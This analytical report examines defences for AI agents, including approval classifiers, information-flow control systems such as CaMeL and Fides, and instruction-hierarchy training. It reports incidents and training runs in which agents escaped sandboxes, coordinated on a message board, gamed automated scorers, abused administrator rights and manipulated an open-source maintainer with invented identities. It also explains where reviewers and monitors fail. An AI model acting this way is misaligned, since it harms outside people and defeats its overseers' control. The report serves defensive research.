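That result is much stronger evidence about the Claude models than about the classifier. With auto mode switched off and no permission checks, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are more informative about adding controls, because the success rate against Sol was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. But full access also removes the sandbox, so the whole difference can't be attributed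 to the reviewer.

The comparison between companies has limits too. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into theirs, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review before Anthropic published the results. Later in August, Willison (2026), the blogger who had asked for independent confirmation, relayed a researcher's report of successful injection attacks on auto mode. In a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command.

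### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

In OpenAI's auto-review, Codex can act freely inside its sandbox and needs approval only to go beyond it (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). A separate Codex agent decides whether to approve the request.

In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

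In tests on artificial cases written by OpenAI, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks in three serious categories. The refusal rate for prompt-injection attacks fell to 90.2% when less serious categories were included. The 90.3% figure doesn't show that auto-review catches overeagerness better than auto mode, because Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% miss rate on real actions.

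OpenAI's reviewer reads more than Anthropic's classifier does. According to the product documentation, *Auto-review*, it reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. This makes it better able to find out who owns a job, but also more exposed to text written by an attacker or by the agent. Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it had this extra text, but that result may not carry over, because OpenAI's reviewer is a different model and can check facts for itself.

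Auto-review was not running during the July incident. OpenAI later tried it on some of the recorded runs. It reports, as a preliminary finding, that auto-review "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions" in each one. The company does not give the number of runs or a percentage.

This is encouraging but hard to interpret. A refusal during a live run changes what happens next. Codex ends its turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, so catching most dangerous actions might have stopped an agent early. But about 700 agents joined the attack and shared what they learned, so one missed action could have helped many of them. Auto-review examines only requests to cross a boundary, and the agents got out through a package server their sandbox allowed them to contact. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the retrospective test reviewed calls to that server because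 they would normally need approval or because they were in the record.

### Does the guard share the agent's weaknesses?

The classifier in Anthropic's March tests was a Claude model checking other Claude models, and OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent checking Codex. If an agent and its reviewer learned from similar data, whatever misleads the agent may also mislead the reviewer.

Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action with probability p, and the guard misses a dangerous action with probability q. The chance that one gets through is p × q only if the guard misses this agent's dangerous actions at the same rate as any others. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the chance is higher.

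There is evidence that models do resemble one another in this way. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge answers from 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. Using another company's model as the guard may therefore help less than hoped, though these tests used exam questions rather than dangerous commands.

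Models also judge their own work too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same action in different settings. The models rated it as safer when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own action. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction.

But telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The bias came mostly from judging an action in the conversation that produced it, and was much weaker when the model saw the action outside that conversation. This supports both companies' choice to use a separate model call for approval decisions. Trębacz and colleagues add that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer has only the approval to decide. Auto mode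 also withholds from its reviewer the text most likely to have misled the agent. If that text contains an attacker's instructions, a reviewer that hasn't read them can reach a different decision from the agent, even when both are the same model.

These measures help least when the model misjudges what a user meant. A fresh copy of Claude may read "clean up the PR" as generously as the first one did. Anthropic's 17% already includes some of this effect, because it comes from real mistakes by Claude and not from attacks that someone else wrote. But the 52 cases would not include a dangerous action that Claude, its classifier and the people involved all failed to notice.

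A model that deliberately hides its aims is an even harder case. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on auto-review to protect against this, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check.

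## Can the agent's plan be made safe by design?

A second model that reviews an agent's actions can be fooled, because it also judges text that may be misleading or incomplete. Some researchers therefore assume that a hostile document can take over any model that reads it, and design the surrounding software so that the document still cannot control who receives an email or trigger a payment. In tests, such designs have stopped nearly all planted instructions, though agents often finish fewer tasks under them. They protect much less against an agent that oversteps on its own initiative.

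### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads risky text such as emails or web pages. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between the two models and stores any risky text under a variable name.

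Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name and requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete all the user's messages, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model can't delete anything. Willison allowed the controller to pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only when the answer must come from a fixed list, such as a set of categories, and the controller has checked that it does.

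Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if one mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker can also trick users into pasting hostile text into their own requests.

Another weakness is that the pattern protects the choice of steps but not the values used in them. If a user asks the assistant to send a file to the contact named in a cover note, the privileged model never reads the note. It passes on whatever name the quarantined model found there, even if a planted instruction has changed that name.

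CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a record of where each value came from. According to TechSpot, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a cut-down version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values derive from untrusted content, and can block a sensitive step, such as sending a message, or ask the user to confirm it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and that CaMeL was the exception.

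### What happens to the request about Bob

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and checks the labels before the data influence an action or leave the system. The technique dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how it works for an agent, using a Microsoft system called Fides.

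Each piece of data in Fides has a trust label (trusted or untrusted) and a reader label, which lists the people allowed to see it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people allowed to see every part may see the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

In the report task, the assistant has to send a reviewed report to Alice, and one of the retrieved documents asks for a copy to go to Bob. An organisation using Fides might label the data like this:

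| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Alice's entry in the directory | Trusted | Anyone |
| The approved records, including the line about Bob | Untrusted | User, reviewer, Alice |
| The draft report, written from the records | Untrusted | User, reviewer, Alice |

The records are untrusted because other people wrote them, and any of those people could have added an instruction.

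In the simplest case, the planner works only with variable names. It has the quarantined model draft the report, passes the draft to the reviewer, looks up Alice in the directory and sends her the result. The planner never reads the line about Bob, so it never tries to write to him and the software has nothing to block. The user sees that the report has gone to Alice, but not that a document contained a request to send Bob a copy. If a colleague wrote that line for a good reason, the request is missed.

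Now suppose the planner opens the document because it can't decide what to do without reading it. Untrusted text is now part of the planner's context, so every later decision counts as untrusted too. Influenced by the line about Bob, the planner requests this call:

send(to = {Alice, Bob}, body = draft)

The software applies two checks:

- **Trust check:** Did the planner choose this call in a trusted context? It didn't, because it had read the document.
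- **Reader check:** Are all the recipients permitted readers of the draft? If R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers, the check requires R ⊆ S. Alice is in S but Bob isn't.

For tools that send data, Costa and colleagues' policies can require a call to pass both checks or only one. This call fails both, so the software blocks it or shows the user an approval prompt. A good prompt would tell the user that Bob is not a permitted reader and that the planner chose him after reading untrusted material. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing labels and origins in approval prompts but leave the design of the prompts to future work.

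If the planner drops Bob and tries to send the report to Alice alone, the trust check still fails but the reader check passes. A policy that requires only one of the two checks to pass allows the planner to send the report.

None of this depends on recognising the line as an attack, so the software would treat a helpful colleague's suggestion in the same way.

The guarantee has limits even here. A planted instruction can still influence the text of the report. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Fides also doesn't stop an observer from learning something from the agent's choice of tools. For instance, if an agent creates a calendar event only when an email requests a meeting, anyone who sees the event learns that an email requested one.

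### Reading without losing the ability to act

Most useful work involves reading what other people wrote. If every document the planner opens makes its later decisions untrusted, it will soon need approval for everything. Fides, Prudentia and APPA each try to reduce this need for approval.

Fides lets the planner ask the quarantined model a narrow question. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner asks for a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a fixed form, then passes that form to the calendar without reading it. An attacker who controls an email can change the answer, but a yes-or-no answer cannot carry further instructions, so an organisation may decide to let the planner act on it. Willison describes a similar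 design for collecting invoices, in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether the file is relevant.

Zhou and Zhang object that a short answer can still decide something important. A one-word answer to "is this draft approved for external release?" determines whether confidential data leave the organisation. A restricted format limits what an attacker can say, but the system still has to check whether the source has the authority to decide.

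Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on top of Fides, gives the planner information about the security policy. Without this information, a planner may open a document unnecessarily and then have its next call blocked. Prudentia's tool descriptions state which calls need a trusted context. Before opening a variable, the planner has to give a reason and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the data, which means declaring them trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if an attacker has added an eleventh task and the user endorses the email without noticing, the agent can carry out that task too.

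*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) deals with what happens after a call is blocked. Labels only become stricter as an agent reads, so an agent that has read something suspicious can't regain trust by reading more. When APPA blocks a call, it identifies permitted steps that would allow the call to go ahead, such as completing a prerequisite or obtaining approval for that exact call.

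The agent can also read risky content in a temporary branch, which starts with a copy of the main agent's context and labels. For example, a support agent can open a branch to read a page on a public issue tracker. The branch may return only a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component. The software checks the format and discards everything else the branch read or wrote. If the organisation has decided to trust values of this kind, the main agent's labels stay the same. A planted instruction could still make the branch report the wrong severity, and discarding the branch does not undo anything it did to outside systems.

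APPA also checks the labels that data will have after a call. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single step. The agent has read nothing confidential before the call, so a check of only the agent's current labels would allow the email.

### Hiding the tools, or the data

Fides and Prudentia treat tool descriptions as trustworthy, although the planner has to read them and an outside company may have written them. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the danger on an earlier system called IsolateGPT. A user wanted fares from two ride-hailing apps, but one app's description included an instruction to leave out the other. The planner followed the instruction, so the user saw only one fare.

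ACE avoids this by planning before the model knows which apps are installed. The model writes an abstract plan using only the user's request. This plan is a short program with invented functions such as "load document" and "summarise text". ACE then matches each function to an installed app, considering every app separately so that one app's description can't exclude another. If two sets of apps could carry out the plan and one set's privileges are a strict subset of the other's, ACE chooses the set with fewer privileges. This rule is narrower than the plan-selection condition discussed earlier, because ACE compares apps for one plan and doesn't look for a less intrusive plan.

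Before running a program, ACE traces how data moves through all of it. If the program loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data, ACE rejects the program. If the program passes, each app runs in its own container. ACE never puts an app's output into a planning model's prompt, so the output can supply a false fare but can't add a step to the plan. The data-flow check relies on the user to label each source correctly and will miss a leak from a mislabelled one.

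*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) makes the more pessimistic assumption that an attacker may control the whole program in which the agent runs. Blocking an email is then not enough, because the agent may already have read a secret and passed it to another agent.

When an agent in SecureClaw asks for an invoice, a gateway outside the agent's control stores the document and returns a reference number and a short summary with details such as the vendor, amount and due date. The agent plans using the number and summary. To send the invoice, it submits a request containing the reference number. A policy engine approves or refuses that exact request, much as in Kodathala and colleagues' approval gateway. A separate program, the executor, verifies the approval, retrieves the document and sends it. If the executor refuses, the agent receives a standard message that may suggest a safer step, such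 as saving a draft.

The agent never holds the full protected document, but the summary releases some of its contents, including text fields of up to 512 characters. In a small test of 24 attacks, no secrets appeared in messages between agents while the gateway was hiding the data. When Ma and Schmid turned off this hiding but left the executor running, secrets appeared in 5 of the 24. The guarantee depends on the gateway, data store, policy engine and executor all working correctly, and on somebody having identified which fields are sensitive.

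### What the scores measure

Researchers most often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and Slack. Each attack is an instruction that conflicts with the user's goal, planted in data the agent will read, such as an email or a file. Researchers run each user task with each attack from the same setting. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal, which gives a task-completion rate and an attack success rate.

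| System | Test and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fides | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 0 (152 without protection) | 41–59% depending on the setting (70–99% without protection) |
| ACE | InjecAgent, GPT-4o with o3-mini | 0 of 1,054 | 75.2% |
| Prudentia | AgentDojo, o3-mini | 0, assuming users refuse every attack | 59.1% with no human approval |
| APPA | AgentThreatBench and Bench-Corp, GPT-5.6 Luna and two others | 0 of 1,320 | 64–91% depending on the test and model |
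| SecureClaw | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 4 of 629 | 60.8% (70.1% without protection) |

For CaMeL and Fides, Kolluri and colleagues put the loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo at up to 30%.

The table doesn't rank the systems, because their tests, models and definitions of success differ. Li and colleagues counted a task as complete if ACE chose the right apps and the apps ran without error. They counted an attack as successful only if one of the attacker's apps ran. About 18% of the tasks failed because ACE did not match the plan to the right app.

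The zeros are also less informative than they look. When Costa and colleagues labelled AgentDojo's data, they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An organisation can't label its data this way because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. With accurate labels and a strict policy, a result of zero is almost guaranteed, so the experiment is better evidence of the protection's drawbacks than of how well it would protect an organisation.

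The 152 successful attacks on unprotected GPT-4o are now mainly of historical interest. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because current frontier models resist its planted instructions without added defences. They also found its tasks too short, since the agent usually reads something, acts once and finishes. Current models still don't resist every attack. In the harsher of their settings, which encouraged models to follow instructions found in data, attacks on agents with no protection or a permissive policy succeeded in 40–69% of AgentThreatBench runs.

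The loss of completed tasks is likely to last longer, although better models reduce it. In the travel setting, Fides completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. The second model is trained to reason at length and made better use of the variables. Other failures come from the policy. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, and Fides then blocks the payment. The user wanted the agent to follow the file in these tasks, but Fides could not detect that. Prudentia's endorsement would let the user indicate it.

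Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing completion rates is unfair to these systems. An unprotected agent gets a high score because the benchmark lets it act freely, but a careful organisation would make it ask before every consequential action. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

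With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that has to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approvals. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, while Fides reached 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia completed nearly as many tasks as Fides (73.2% against 75.7%) and needed about half as many approvals (an average of 19.2 across the benchmark, against 36.8).

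This is a strong argument for labels, but the calculation assumes that people refuse every attack, and the testers in Anthropic's study fell far short of that. Prudentia's users would see fewer prompts, which should help, but nobody has tested whether users would read them.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the site and model, but they never diverted Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. These tasks suit the design unusually well, though, because the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading the hidden text.

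APPA's lead over Fides needs similar caution. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 long office tasks that Kravchenko and colleagues wrote themselves, APPA completed 87–91% of tasks, while two versions of Fides completed 36–46% and let through 26–35% of attacks. Kravchenko and colleagues also wrote the policies for Fides, which lacked rules that the benchmark tests, such as limits on exact recipients. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about Fides's design. Tests that removed parts of APPA provide better evidence. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the suggested ways to recover from a block. No attacks succeeded against any of these versions, so the recovery features mostly helped APPA complete tasks.

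### When nobody has attacked the agent

These guarantees mainly cover cases where untrusted data steers the agent. Kolluri and colleagues state that information-flow control can't rule out harm from a model that invents facts or misreads the task. In their view, passing a policy check can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not in general.

In one Fides test, for example, a user asked the agent to change their bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see the amounts and dates, which were trusted, but Fides hid the untrusted descriptions. The agent decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for. Costa and colleagues note that this broke no policy. If the agent had read the description, its context would have become untrusted and Fides would have blocked the change.

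Vague requests cause the same trouble. If a user says "clean up old branches", the planner has to decide what counts as old. The request is trusted, and a list of branches from the company's own code repository probably is too. Deleting a colleague's branch would then pass the trust check. The reader check wouldn't apply, because the agent isn't sending anything. So labels alone would not have caught the mistakes of this kind that auto mode missed in Ji and colleagues' test.

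In SecureClaw's tests, the policy permitted all four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo. Three involved the wrong person or missing context, and one applied a permitted action to the wrong object. A more detailed policy could have stopped them, but somebody would have had to write it. Ma and Schmid do not claim that every action their policy permits is what the user intended.

Labels can still stop some overreach if an organisation requires each call to pass both checks. Suppose the report assistant has read no untrusted text and decides to upload the records to a hosted analysis service because that would be faster. The service is not a permitted reader, so requiring both checks would block the upload. If passing one check is enough, the upload goes ahead because the planner chose it in a trusted context. Costa and colleagues reason that a release chosen in a trusted context can be assumed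 to be intentional. That is a fair assumption when the concern is attackers, but here the agent chose the release without the user intending it.

If a call has to pass both checks, the reader check stops the upload. This stricter rule limits harmful actions the agent comes up with itself as well as those an attacker prompts, so it seems the better choice for confidential material. The drawback is that the software will also flag cases where the user wants to share something with a new person, and the agent will need approval to send anything after opening an untrusted document.

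Fixing the plan in advance can also restrain an overeager agent. Under CaMeL or ACE, the agent in Anthropic's log could have looked for other credentials only if its plan already included that step. Otherwise, the task would have failed. A user could also read the plan before it runs, as many Claude Code users seem to do.

But if the agent must write its plan before seeing any data, it has to guess at whatever is uncertain or plan for each possibility in advance. This suits routine office work better than programming, where the next step usually depends on the result of the last test. Fides, Prudentia and APPA let the agent change its plan as it learns more, which also gives it more room to overstep. No design covered here both lets the agent respond freely to whatever it finds and guarantees that it will respond as the user wants.

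A model with aims of its own could write a harmful plan from the start. CaMeL, Fides and Prudentia protect the planner from hostile text but otherwise trust it. SecureClaw and APPA do not trust the planner. In a test that simulated a hostile agent, SecureClaw refused all 25 forged, altered or repeated requests. But a hostile agent can still do anything the policy allows. In the report task, it could send Alice a false report, because the policy controls who receives the report but cannot check whether it is true.

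## Can the model be trained or instructed to stay within its limits?

An agent's behaviour within the limits set by the surrounding software depends on the model's tendencies, which developers shape through training and through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI regards a model's underlying alignment, roughly its inclination to act as people intend, as "the main lever" for avoiding harm from misaligned behaviour. Training and prompts have greatly reduced harmful behaviour in tests, but training also appears to have taught one of OpenAI's models to attack its surroundings.

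### Which instruction wins

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call a model's failure to separate instructions from data "instruction boundary collapse". Developers try to prevent it by training the model to rank instructions by source, an arrangement known as the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order:

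system ≻ developer ≻ user ≻ tool

System messages come from the company that made the model, and developer messages come from whoever built the application. Tool messages, which contain the results of tool calls, rank lowest because anyone may have written them.

The model works down the list. If B(i−1) is the set of responses that the higher levels still allow, and C(i) the set that would satisfy the next level's instructions, then

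B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if at least one response is in both sets, and B(i) = B(i−1) if none is.

The model obeys a lower-ranked instruction unless doing so would break a higher-ranked one. Suppose the user wants the report sent to Alice and nobody else, and a retrieved document contains an instruction to send Bob a copy. The model ignores the document's instruction because it conflicts with the user's. But if the user says only "send it to Alice", copying in Bob contradicts nothing, and under a literal reading of the rule the model should do it. Ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't establish whether a document's author had the authority to give any.

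Ranking instructions also does little to prevent overreach. When an agent decides by itself to upload records to a faster service, it isn't following any message that could be ranked. The hierarchy helps only if someone has already stated a limit that the upload would break.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can fail. It may overlook an instruction, misjudge which instruction takes priority, or reason correctly and then break the rule. Long conversations make failures harder to study, because many turns may separate a limit from the text that conflicts with it. Tests have also been rather artificial. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an earlier benchmark, supplied the tool calls and their results in advance, so the model never had to choose its own actions.

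### Training against an attacker who adapts

A developer can also train a model on documents that contain planted instructions, rewarding it when it ignores them and continues the user's task. By 2025 several models trained this way had excellent scores, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that such scores meant little. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and let attackers revise their attempts after seeing the results. The attackers then succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

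A model trained to resist injections had let through 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but it let through 96% when Nasr and colleagues used attacks adapted to the defence. Two defences that relied on prompts, by marking trusted text or repeating the user's request, had let through as little as 1% of standard attacks but let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 participants collectively found a successful attack for every scenario.

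The trained models had learned to resist a fixed collection of attacks. Research on image recognition had run into the same problem years earlier, and found that training gives real protection only if the attacker keeps searching for new weaknesses while the training is under way. Guo and colleagues followed that advice with GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model:

1. The researchers prepare a simple high-ranked instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it.
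2. An attacker model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini disobey. It tries the message, sees the result and revises, up to a set number of attempts.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that pass the check more likely in future.

The attacks get harder as the model improves, because the attacker always works against the latest version. A model could score well in this training just by refusing anything that mentions a password, so Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's helpfulness score on safety tests dropped from 0.773 to 0.613.

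Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one, CyberSecEval 2. The model kept its scores in science and mathematics, though its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

The most useful result comes from a test in which OpenAI paid 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded at a given challenge shared a bounty, usually $510, and participants could refine their attacks as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). The figure fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers.

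This result, against attackers who adapt, is much better than the 2025 defences achieved, but human attackers still succeeded on about one task in nine. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate started low and rose during training. Their tasks also involved things like secret PINs and banned words, so the human test measures obedience under attack and provides little evidence about whether an agent will overstep its limits when no one is attacking it.

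Larger models have improved too, and no attack succeeded against recent Claude models in the Trajectory Labs test. But that test repeated the same scenarios, so it is better evidence of reliability on those scenarios than of resistance to an attacker with weeks to study the model. The 2025 figures are out of date for current models, but they still seem valid as a warning against reading too much into zero successful attacks on a fixed test.

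### Knowing the rule and breaking it

Another approach, deliberative alignment, trains a model to write out its reasoning about the rules before it acts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends it for conflicts between instructions, so that the model identifies the conflict and works out which source takes priority. This ought to help in situations that the training never covered, because the model can apply a rule instead of relying only on learned behavior. Testers can also compare the model's written reasoning with its actions.

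The July incident at OpenAI shows how this can fall short. METR found that the prompts told agents to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. The agents discussed this restriction at length, then put enormous effort into getting around it. Reasoning is supposed to help agents identify the rule correctly, and these agents had already done so.

The agents seem to have treated the restriction as something the scorer would check. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of what they had done, and the reasoning METR examined was about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Presenting a rule mainly as a condition for passing may encourage a model to look compliant, but this is a guess, since METR didn't test other wordings.

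### What the training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. OpenAI reviewed the training of the research model that drove the attack and found that the training had sometimes given high scores to unwanted behaviour.

In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the post. It received a reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its outputs with those of a hidden original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and also received a reward.

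OpenAI reviewed the recorded reasoning and found that this kind of probing became more frequent over a training run, and was especially common when tools or internet access that the agent expected were missing or broken. OpenAI says it has so many training tasks that it is difficult to make sure each one can be solved as intended. A configuration mistake can therefore reward the model for going outside its limits.

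OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official messaging tool, and believes they generalised from this to communicating through channels of their own. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

The same tendencies then appeared in ExploitGym, where no OpenAI model had ever solved nearly any of the tasks that agents discussed. Participation in the agents' message board also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning an agent could do on its task. OpenAI had set some of these limits on reasoning far above anything in its products. An agent that works for longer also has more time to find the message board, so the increase does not establish that more reasoning makes a model less scrupulous.

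This evidence makes it plausible that training strengthened the behaviour, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the faulty rewards to see whether the probing disappeared. METR did not investigate the training, so there is no outside check on this part of the account.

OpenAI now plans to add examples about unauthorised access and harm to third parties early in training, and to penalise misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning. It will also train agents to be wary of messages from unverified channels. Staff will use set thresholds to decide when to intervene if bad behaviour increases during a run.

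Some evidence suggests that such changes work. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a new test, informed by the incident, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and may go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Evidently, a very capable model doesn't have to behave as the research model did.

The improvement was smaller on more ordinary work. OpenAI's system card for Astra says the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The new test resembles an incident that OpenAI was trying hard not to repeat, so it may show Astra at its best. The system card also says that the results are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. MindStudio, a software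 vendor, reports that Astra left the permitted scope in 2 of 500 runs of simulated cybersecurity challenges, even after testers had rewritten the rules to forbid this more explicitly.

### Writing the limits into the prompt

A system prompt adds text for the model to take into account without changing the model itself, so a company can write one for a particular job and change it the same day. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes an ideal case in which a well-trained model follows a strong system prompt whatever it reads later. The prompt's effect therefore depends on how the model was trained to rank instructions. Guo and colleagues found that, with a safety policy in its system prompt, their retrained model gave unsafe responses 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original.

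After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI's research evaluations use short, generic system prompts, while the prompts in Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt could reduce the model's tendency to attack such infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

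That is an impressive effect for so little effort, but the comparison changed the harness and the prompt together, so the wording may account for only part of it. OpenAI gives the ratio without the underlying rates, and its report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another. OpenAI also writes that the rate "can" drop by that much, which may describe the best configuration rather than the typical one.

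### Ten runs out of 122

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example of what agents may do when nobody states the limits. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents worked inside virtual machines with internet access, which AISI allowed so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters for dangerous cybersecurity work.

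In 10 of AISI's runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour.

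AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders or manipulating people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The misconfigured prompts explain only part of the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

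Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. Those settings did make the actions possible, but they included no suggestion that an agent should invent people to deceive a volunteer, and most runs under the same conditions went as intended.

The 21% is not a reliable estimate of a general rate for Mythos 5. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left online. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real. The study does not show how much a clear prohibition would have helped, because no group of agents received one. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents suggest that the effect of a prohibition varies by model.

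### What a hundredfold reduction leaves

Suppose one run in 1,000 leads to an attack on an outside system, and that better training and prompts make this 100 times less likely. The starting rate is an assumption. It lies between AISI's 10 in 122 and the six in 141,006 that Anthropic found in its first review. The new probability is p = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one attack in N runs is

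1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of runs | Expected attacks before | Expected attacks after | Chance of at least one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | more than 99.99% |

With this improvement, a small company may never see an attack, but a large developer runs its models far more often. OpenAI's review of past training and testing alone covered millions of runs, and in a million runs the company should still expect about ten attacks, down from about 1,000. That reduction is well worth having, but each remaining attack can do as much damage as before.

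The assumption of independence is also optimistic in one respect, because one agent that gets out can make others more likely to follow. In both OpenAI's and AISI's incidents, agents left messages or tools that other agents picked up.

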